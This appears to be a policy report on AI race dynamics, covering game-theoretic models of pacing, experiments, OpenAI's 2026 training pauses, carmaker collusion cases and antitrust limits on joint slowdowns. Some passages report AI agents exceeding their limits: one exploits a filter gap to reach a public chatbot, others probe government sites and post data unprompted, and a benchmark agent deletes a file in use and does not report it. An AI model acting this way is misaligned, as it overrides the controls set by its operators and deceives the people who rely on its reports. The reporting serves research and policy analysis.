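Between the two cutoffs, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the effective hazard is 9% a year and the leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed progress ahead of the follower. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the follower then slows down too, but only 3.40 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to race as well. Racing from the start is worth 3.45. The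 leader therefore gives up its lead only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up.

A grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either speeds up and then both race forever, can support that expectation. When each firm can see the other's progress immediately, a firm that cheats gets no head start, so it trades pacing, worth 4.0 years of profit, for a race worth 3.45. The price example needed a minimum discount factor because the cheating firm had the market to itself for a quarter. With instant detection, the grim trigger works as long as both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

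But this threat may not be very convincing. After a single breach, both firms would still earn more by going back to pacing, so each would be tempted to forgive the other. A firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep pacing. Punishing a rival by racing also risks a disaster, whereas a price war only costs the firms money. If a firm misread a rival's ordinary progress as cheating, a grim trigger would start a permanent race by mistake. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms with unreliable information about each other can use temporary price wars instead of permanent ones. A temporary race would be a milder punishment than a permanent one, but it would still risk a disaster.

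Whether rivals hold back also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. A pause doesn't remove the danger from existing models, so the firms remain exposed to it, without growing, until safety catches up. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9% a year, two evenly matched firms will wait only if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed progress above the threshold, a gap that takes about 15 months of pausing to close. Tacit restraint is therefore more likely to work if it starts early, when the danger is also harder to see.

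Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe, either. In this example, if the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than 20% a year, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing dangerous technology than by pacing.

### Models that rivals can't see

A developer can train a more capable model and use it internally before competitors know it exists. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that stops holding back can then race unnoticed for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead the rival can't close, because both are now developing at full speed.

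With a constant hazard of 9% a year, racing in secret would be worth 4.17 years of profit if the rival never noticed and 3.45 if it noticed at once. Pacing is worth 4.0, so it can last if the rival would notice racing soon enough. The table shows the longest delay in noticing at which pacing can last for several hazards, calculated from the paper's formula.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
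|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Tripling all the yearly rates in the example would cut the delays to a third, so 0.9 years would become three and a half months. The tripled rates are probably closer to the speed of AI development. Racing also remains an equilibrium, whatever the delay.

Developers could therefore benefit from letting outsiders watch their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests frontier models, could track what each developer has built but not yet released. To support a grim trigger, the evaluator would have to report how capable the internal models are. Reporting safety spending wouldn't be enough, because a developer could spend more on safety and speed up at the same time.

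The paper assumes that a model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. This seems wrong for AI agents, which can do damage during training. If undeployed models are dangerous, secrecy is worse than the table suggests, because a firm that believes its rival is pacing may already face the risk of a race.

### Doubts about the other side

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop but never restart. The risk comes only from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, the race ends as soon as each would prefer to stop if the other did. At that point, either firm can end the race by stopping first, because the other will follow.

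If one firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the rival pulls ahead in the meantime and the danger continues. In the paper's example, the discount rate is 10% a year and racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. That is a very long delay, so slow news alone does little harm when the risk is this extreme.

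Distrust is a much bigger problem. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If news takes two years on average, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together, but they may also race forever.
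- Above 17%, a firm may find it worthwhile to stop first. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4%.

These levels of trust are low because the risk is so high. If the chance of disaster in the first year were 45% instead of 63%, a firm would need to be at least 38% sure of its rival before it might stop first. No amount of trust helps a rational firm if its rival turns out to be a fanatic.

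Faster news about rivals can make it harder for firms to hold back. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting. In the example, with trust at about 8%, firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. If news takes less than about seven months, it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first. Between those delays, in every equilibrium the firms race to disaster. An evaluator whose reports were only slightly faster than rumour could therefore do harm, but only within a narrow range of trust.

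Fudenberg and Koh also consider a background risk that persists after the firms stop. A high but steady background risk doesn't restrain them, because stopping won't remove it. A higher one prolongs the race, since firms that are likely to be ruined anyway have less to protect.

AI developers can restart after a pause, so the assumption that stopping is permanent describes them poorly. According to the paper's conclusion, firms that can restart may use the threat of restarting to support an early stop, or to prolong a race that would otherwise have ended sooner.

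### How people play the game

Experiments can show whether players end up holding back when doing so would benefit both. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them at random and told each to act as a company in a technological race. The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. The two players in a pair couldn't talk to each other, but after every round each saw what the other had done.

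In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they were level, each got 50.

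A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The table compares how often people chose Unsafe after the first round with what a player would earn on average if both sides always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points if both are always Safe | Points if both are always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
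|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a pair that always played Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as a pair that always played Unsafe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They faced the same temptation as a firm that can undercut a rival's price by a cent. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and raises the average payoff from 59 points to about 99, even at the highest risk.

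Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict their play. Neither prediction held. When the researchers later searched the data, they found that the rival's last move mattered most. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had done so. This fits the idea that players punish or copy each other, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. In the researchers' preplanned statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual standard of significance.

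The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often. But in the most detailed analyses, this effect depended on what both players had just done, and it was significant in only one of two versions.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves and recorded 60 players' histories for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the strategy with the highest payoff for a pair of identical players. The rival's last move best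 predicted Sonnet's choices, as it did people's, but not those of most of the other models.

The experiment also included races with three, four and five players, which offer some evidence on whether restraint gets harder with more rivals. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

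The models' choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Telling a model to act as a cautious or a bold executive changed how often it played Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time.

Neither experiment tests the shared catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's theory, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Companies also have staff, lawyers and years to think, unlike people playing for a few pounds. Still, the results with people suggest that restraint doesn't arise just because it would benefit the players, especially when a tiny lead is enough to win the prize.

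### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in. (Accounts differ on whether the pause began in July or August.) The second was broader, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes the incident that led to it. On September 20, an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

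OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had staged further attacks on its own system to look for weaknesses. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

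The company was under pressure for other reasons. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it announced the pause hours after disclosing a review of incidents on federal websites over the summer. Agents had found keys to government data at the Department of Education, and had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

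Rivals don't seem to have slowed down in response, even though the idea had a good deal of public support. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, and there is no sign that another leading developer stopped training in September. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined in, and Dario Amodei had agreed that this would be better for the world. In September, Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier.

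In the theory, this preference for slowing down together but not alone falls between the two cutoffs. But OpenAI's pauses aren't a good test of whether developers can act on it. Both followed failures of OpenAI's own controls, and OpenAI had reasons to fix those whatever its rivals did, including lawsuits and the threat of regulation. A rival that believed its own controls were sound had no particular reason to stop. The September pause was also too short for rivals to gain much from it or lose much by joining.

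The pauses show that developers get better information about a rival's restraint than about its cheating. OpenAI had good reason to publicize that it was stopping, and outsiders learned of the September pause within days. No developer has a similar reason to announce that it has secretly sped up, though its rivals would need to know this to punish it. A firm may therefore hear of a rival's pause soon enough to follow its example, but it learns of cheating only when the rival puts out its next release.

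### Newcomers, governments and optimists

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and pacing works because the follower stops once it has caught up. If several developers are close behind, every one of them has to stop when it catches up. Suppose the American leaders halved their speed while open-weight developers, three months behind, continued at full speed. The open-weight developers would catch up in six months. If they then kept going, the leaders would have lost their advantage without making anyone much safer. Scarce compute makes this less likely by slowing the followers, but doesn't rule it out.

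Some of those followers are Chinese, so governments' aims matter too. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government may care about military strength or prestige as well as profit. Condon reports that when President Trump was asked about the dangers in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. A government with that attitude could press its own companies to keep going even if they would rather hold back.

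The model also assumes that both firms agree on how dangerous racing is. If one believes the hazard is 9% a year and the other believes it is 3%, the optimist expects to earn more from a race and speeds up despite the other's threat to race. Such an optimist is more likely when there are more developers. If each has a 20% chance of believing that the risk is too low to justify pacing, the chance of at least one optimist is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. These calculations treat the developers' beliefs as independent, but a narrowly avoided disaster might bring those beliefs closer together.

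Even if the firms cooperated perfectly, they would guard only against their own losses. In the example, two firms that agreed that the hazard was a constant 4% a year would both choose to race, although that hazard gives a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. If they also counted some of the public's losses, they would start pacing at a lower hazard. Harm that falls only on outsiders wouldn't restrain them. They might also use the same threats to keep each other from spending more on safety.

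## Could developers settle on a low common standard of safety?

Developers that undercut each other on price may still avoid competing on safety. If one developer shows that a precaution works, customers and governments may soon demand it from every developer. All of them then have to pay for it, and the one that went first loses its advantage. Each may therefore prefer to skip the precaution, as long as the others do too.

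### When going first doesn't pay

Suppose two developers each make a profit of $10 billion a year. For $1 billion a year, either could add a monitoring system that stops its agents from deleting customers' files. If only one adds it, that developer wins enough customers to raise its profit to $12 billion, and its rival's profit falls to $7 billion. If both add it, neither wins customers from the other, and each one's profit falls to $9 billion because of the cost.

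| | B leaves it out | B adds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves it out** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| **A adds it** | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If the two developers had to decide once and for all, both would add the system, because each earns more with it whatever the other does. A developer that adds it earns $12 billion instead of $10 billion if the other leaves it out, and $9 billion instead of $7 billion if the other adds it too. Competition would make the product safer, but the developers could each earn $1 billion more by agreeing to leave the system out.

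In practice, B can copy A. If A adds the system first, it earns an extra $2 billion a year until B catches up, and $1 billion a year less than before from then on. Let *g* be the yearly gain from having the system alone, *c* the yearly loss once both have it, and *T* the number of years before B copies it. If δ is the yearly discount factor, A gains by going first only if

δ^*T* < *g*/(*g* + *c*).

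With δ at 0.9, A profits from adding the system only if its lead lasts almost four years. If B could copy the system within a year, A would have to gain more than $9 billion a year from having it alone. The two developers might therefore leave the system out for years without ever discussing it. They don't need a grim trigger either, because B would copy the system anyway to earn $9 billion instead of $7 billion, and that is enough to deter A.

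A small developer has a stronger reason to adopt the system first, since it has many customers to win and few of its own to monitor. Once both developers have the system, neither will drop it alone, because doing so would cut its profit from $9 billion to $7 billion. The industry can therefore settle on a high standard as well as a low one.

Firms don't normally need to agree with each other to leave out a precaution that protects only outsiders. But a firm might gain by adopting it first if that brought good publicity, or if the firm held a patent that rivals would have to pay to use once the law required the precaution. American carmakers removed both incentives.

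### The American carmakers' smog agreement

In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of the smog over Los Angeles to petrol vapour from cars. The carmakers responded through their trade association, whose members made nearly 99% of American cars and trucks. A confidential Justice Department memo, which Representative Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971), describes their agreement and recommends criminal charges.

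In 1955 the companies signed an agreement to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging each other. They also agreed to announce any new device together, to install it on the same date, and not to compete for publicity about smog. A committee paper from January 1958 records the understanding that no company should expect a competitive advantage from "being the first, or claiming to be the first" to offer a device.

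Free patent sharing removed the carmakers' main commercial reason to invent an exhaust device. The head of General Motors' fuels department had written that the only hope of a return on such devices was a law requiring them. Under ordinary patents, that law could have made the inventing company rich, because its rivals would have had to pay it royalties. Under the agreement they would pay nothing, so a company lost nothing by waiting for another to do the research. The agreement also hurt outside inventors. If one carmaker licensed an outsider's device, the others could license it at the same royalty, so the inventor couldn't get them to bid against each other.

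The clearest example of delay concerns a valve that returned fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, to be burned. These fumes made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. General Motors found in 1959 that an existing valve would stop them. Military engines had used it since before the Second World War to keep out mud and sand. The trade association estimated that the valve would cost the customer about $10.

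General Motors could have fitted the valve without the other companies, because the patent agreement didn't yet cover crankcase devices. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to include these devices and fitted the valve to all 1961 models sold in California. A 1959 American Motors document says that announcing the plan early might slow regulation in the state.

The rest of the country had to wait until the 1963 models, although the companies' engineers thought they could fit the valve a year earlier. Ford already sold it nationwide as an optional extra, and one of its engineers saw no obstacle to putting it on every 1962 car. Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that his division could do so if General Motors made it compulsory, but "would not willingly do so". Two smaller companies, American Motors and Studebaker-Packard, were prepared to fit it to all their 1962 cars, but neither did.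 The association's board chose 1963 only after a senator threatened legislation.

General Motors may also have pressured Chrysler for getting ahead. Chrysler had found a way to meet California's exhaust standard without a separate treatment device, and had received a lot of publicity for it. In 1962 General Motors proposed that the companies publicize their smog work more. An internal American Motors letter reports the suspicion that this proposal was a "veiled threat" to drown out Chrysler's publicity unless Chrysler slowed down. If so, General Motors was using the fear of retaliation to hold safety back.

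The Justice Department sued four carmakers and their association on January 10, 1969. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without bringing charges, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The two sides settled with a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. States and cities objected because they hoped for a judgment or an admission of liability that would help them claim damages. The carmakers refused to admit anything, and the judge approved the decree in October. The Justice Department kept the evidence, which claimants could get if they showed good cause.

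Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) reports that the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still banned agreements to delay emission-control devices but allowed lawful joint research. It also required the companies to license their old shared patents to anyone for free. The modified judgment expired after five years.

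Fifteen states went further in State of Washington et al.'s *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They asked the Supreme Court to order the carmakers to speed up their research, and alleged that in 1962 and 1963 the carmakers had also delayed an improved valve that California planned to require.

No trial tested these claims, and the memo gives only the prosecutors' side. In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that they did not have to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. Time's *Autos* points out that the federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on smog. But the evidence for the valve's one-year delay is strong, because it comes from the carmakers' own engineers. The committees the companies set up to solve the smog problem also gave them a way to coordinate the delay.

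### The German carmakers' small tanks

The second case involved engineers who met regularly to discuss a technology that already worked. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A car can remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into its exhaust, but it has to carry the AdBlue in a tank. If a 20-litre tank has to last 20,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre every 1,000 kilometres, even if more would clean the exhaust better.

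Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of these tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much AdBlue their cars would use. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, dates this conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. According to EUbusiness, the Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. Each company could therefore be fairly sure that the others wouldn't release a much cleaner car.

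Daimler revealed the cartel and paid no fine. The Commission opened its case in 2017 and brought formal charges in 2019. In July 2021 it fined the other two groups, Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. Both companies settled. DieselNet describes the decision as the first in the EU to punish a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

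BMW disputes how much the talks affected its cars. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group says that it consistently built larger tanks than the working groups had agreed, and that the Commission acknowledged this. The case is therefore better evidence that the companies coordinated than that their coordination made every car dirtier.

The Commission's letter also lists eight kinds of cooperation that the Commission saw no reason to act against. For example, the companies had designed a common filler neck so that drivers could refill from any bottle or pump. They had also written joint minimum quality requirements for parts, but each company could still demand more. Unlike an understanding about how much is enough, a shared minimum doesn't discourage a more careful company from doing better.

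In both cases, the authorities took years to act. The American companies signed their agreement 14 years before the government sued, and the German talks had been over for about three years when the Commission opened its case. Investigators also had letters, minutes or a confession. They would find it much harder to prove that AI developers were holding back on safety simply because each expected the others to do the same.

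### AI safeguards that depend on rivals

There is no public evidence that AI developers have made a secret agreement of this kind. But their safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they will require for dangerous capabilities, have openly made some of those safeguards depend on what rivals do. Developers revise these frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to remain more protective than the other developer.
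- **Anthropic.** The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic would instead delay dangerous work if it believed it had a significant lead.
- **Google DeepMind.** The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that some safeguards do much less good if other developers don't adopt them. Google DeepMind's own use of the framework's protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

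The case for such clauses is strongest when an attacker can choose between models. Suppose two equally capable models could help an attacker make a weapon, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% if both developers have safeguards and 5% if either doesn't. Once one developer drops its safeguards, the other's no longer prevent anything, because the attacker will use the unprotected model. Keeping those safeguards would still cost the second developer money and might drive its customers to the less careful one.

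The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose there are two developers, and each one's model has a 5% chance of escaping control without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. If one developer has no safeguards, the other can still reduce the chance that at least one model escapes from 9.8% to 6.0% by keeping its own. A clause that treats both dangers alike would remove this protection.

A clause of this kind could also discourage a developer from weakening its safeguards, since it would know that its rivals might weaken theirs in response. But if every developer had the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. If the first two only have to stay slightly more protective than the third, both could drop to just above 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk makes this less likely, but it may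 not prevent a gradual decline. Ten successive changes that each raise the risk by 1% would together raise it by more than 10%, even though no single change might be considered meaningful.

Open-weight models make the problem worse, because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards. If such models reach a dangerous capability three months after the leading closed models, a developer could argue that its own safeguards against misuse are fully justified for only those three months. That argument is reasonable for criminals who can run the open model themselves. But many would-be attackers lack the skill or the chips to do that, so a clause that automatically relaxed safeguards once open models caught up would still be a mistake.

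### Do AI developers behave alike?

If developers had settled on a low common standard, their models should perform about equally badly on safety tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

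The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reports the results at the high end.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
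| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, which would be unlikely if all developers had settled on the same low standard. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, so they have apparently put more effort into this problem than their rivals or found better methods. Independent scores also make it easier for a careful developer to win customers, which raises *g* in the formula above.

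However, Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Much of the variation is between models from the same company, so one model's score is weak evidence of a developer's overall standard. Differences between developers also don't rule out an agreement. BMW built larger tanks than its working groups had agreed, and Chrysler moved ahead of other carmakers on exhaust control while it belonged to the smog agreement.

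Customers also notice cheating, so developers have a commercial reason to compete to reduce it. The gap between OpenAI and Google is narrower for misuse, which mostly harms people other than the customer. On Gray Swan's tests of whether a single attempt can break a model's safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon failed 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. Neon's rate is ten times Astra's for cheating, but only about four times for chemical weapons and twice for biological ones. We would expect this pattern if developers competed harder to prevent harm to customers than harm to third parties, but a comparison of two models can't establish that they do.

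Even the best score may not be good enough. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of real tasks, a company that gave it a thousand tasks a day would have it cheat about eight times a day. The true rate could be higher, since tests can miss cheating. For that reason, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests, treats the results as lower bounds. InternetUA also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

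Ratings of companies' safety practices show a similar spread, but also a common weakness. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored higher than a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. These grades are judgments and are a year old. If developers share a low standard, it is probably on preventing existential catastrophe, since each is tempted to leave the precautions to its rivals.

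## May developers lawfully agree to slow down?

AI developers who agree to be more careful could get into legal trouble similar to that of the carmakers who agreed to do less about pollution. Under American antitrust law, a good motive rarely excuses an agreement between rivals to compete less.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it applies only to agreements. If OpenAI tests its next model for an extra month and Google notices and does the same, neither has broken section 1. Tacit collusion is therefore mostly legal, whether it keeps prices high or keeps dangerous models off the market. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike, to get a case past its first stage.

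If there is an agreement, courts judge it in one of two ways. Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts accept no justification for them. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output the same way. Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive measure would have achieved it.

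*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development might well count as a limit on output, because the developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court agreed, evidence about the dangers of AI would make no difference. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. Suppose 100 million subscribers each lose $5 a month in value for six months because a better model arrives late. Their losses would total $3 billion, so a single developer could owe $9 billion.

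### When safety was no defence

Developers would want a court to apply the rule of reason, but even that might not help them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

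The society's economic argument was reasonable. Klein and Leffler showed three years later how prices close to cost can eliminate quality that buyers can't see. But the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not consider whether competition was bad for a particular profession.

The ruling still leaves room for agreements that make competition work better. For example, developers could agree on a test that lets customers compare how often coding agents delete files, which would benefit buyers and make developers compete harder. An agreement to hold back models that could help criminals attack hospitals is harder to defend, because it protects the hospitals by reducing competition, and the hospitals may not be customers. Antitrust law therefore leaves the least room for agreements to prevent third-party harm and shared catastrophes, the dangers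 that competition handles worst.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI developers because the risks of their technology are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But no lawyer could promise a developer that, since in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court again refused special treatment for restraints that supposedly serve a social purpose.

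### From shared findings to a joint pause

Sharing safety findings is probably the form of cooperation with the least legal risk. If Anthropic tells Google how an agent escaped from its test environment, Google can fix the same flaw and compete as hard as before. The risk grows if they also discuss unreleased models, because a developer that learns its rivals have nothing better coming out this year has less reason to hurry.

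Joint testing carries a similar risk. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated the safety of their models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. If so, antitrust law discouraged joint testing before release, when testing could have prevented the most harm.

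Common standards are riskier because companies can use them to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which they said was a fire hazard. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court allowed the resulting antitrust verdict to stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A standard for AI that only the largest developers could afford to meet would raise the same suspicion. The German carmakers' tanks illustrate a different danger, that competitors will reach an understanding about how much safety is enough.

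A joint pause is the legally riskiest kind of agreement, though the risk depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and tell the other developers, who would then pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main reason |
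|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Higher | One developer's failed test stops its rivals' work |
| All sign a formal agreement to pause | Highest | The developers openly agree to limit output |

A pause is most likely to work if developers make firm commitments, notify each other, allow outside checks, and punish cheating, but all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

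An older promise in OpenAI's charter could cause the same problem. If another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The decision to stop competing would be unilateral, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the help, which would create an agreement between them. The promise's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

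European Union law has a similar prohibition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development, and also covers coordination short of an agreement. But it makes an explicit exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to wider society can count only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers in the affected market. A pause that prevented a worldwide catastrophe might pass that test, since customers would be among those saved, but the developers would have to prove that the danger was real and that no less restrictive measure would work.

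### The call to pace the frontier

These questions became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Even a public offer like this carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has treated unanswered invitations to collude as violations of the FTC Act.

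After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive took up the petition's phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

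1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the danger. Coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is the economic argument for a common rule, but a prosecutor might describe a cartel in much the same way.

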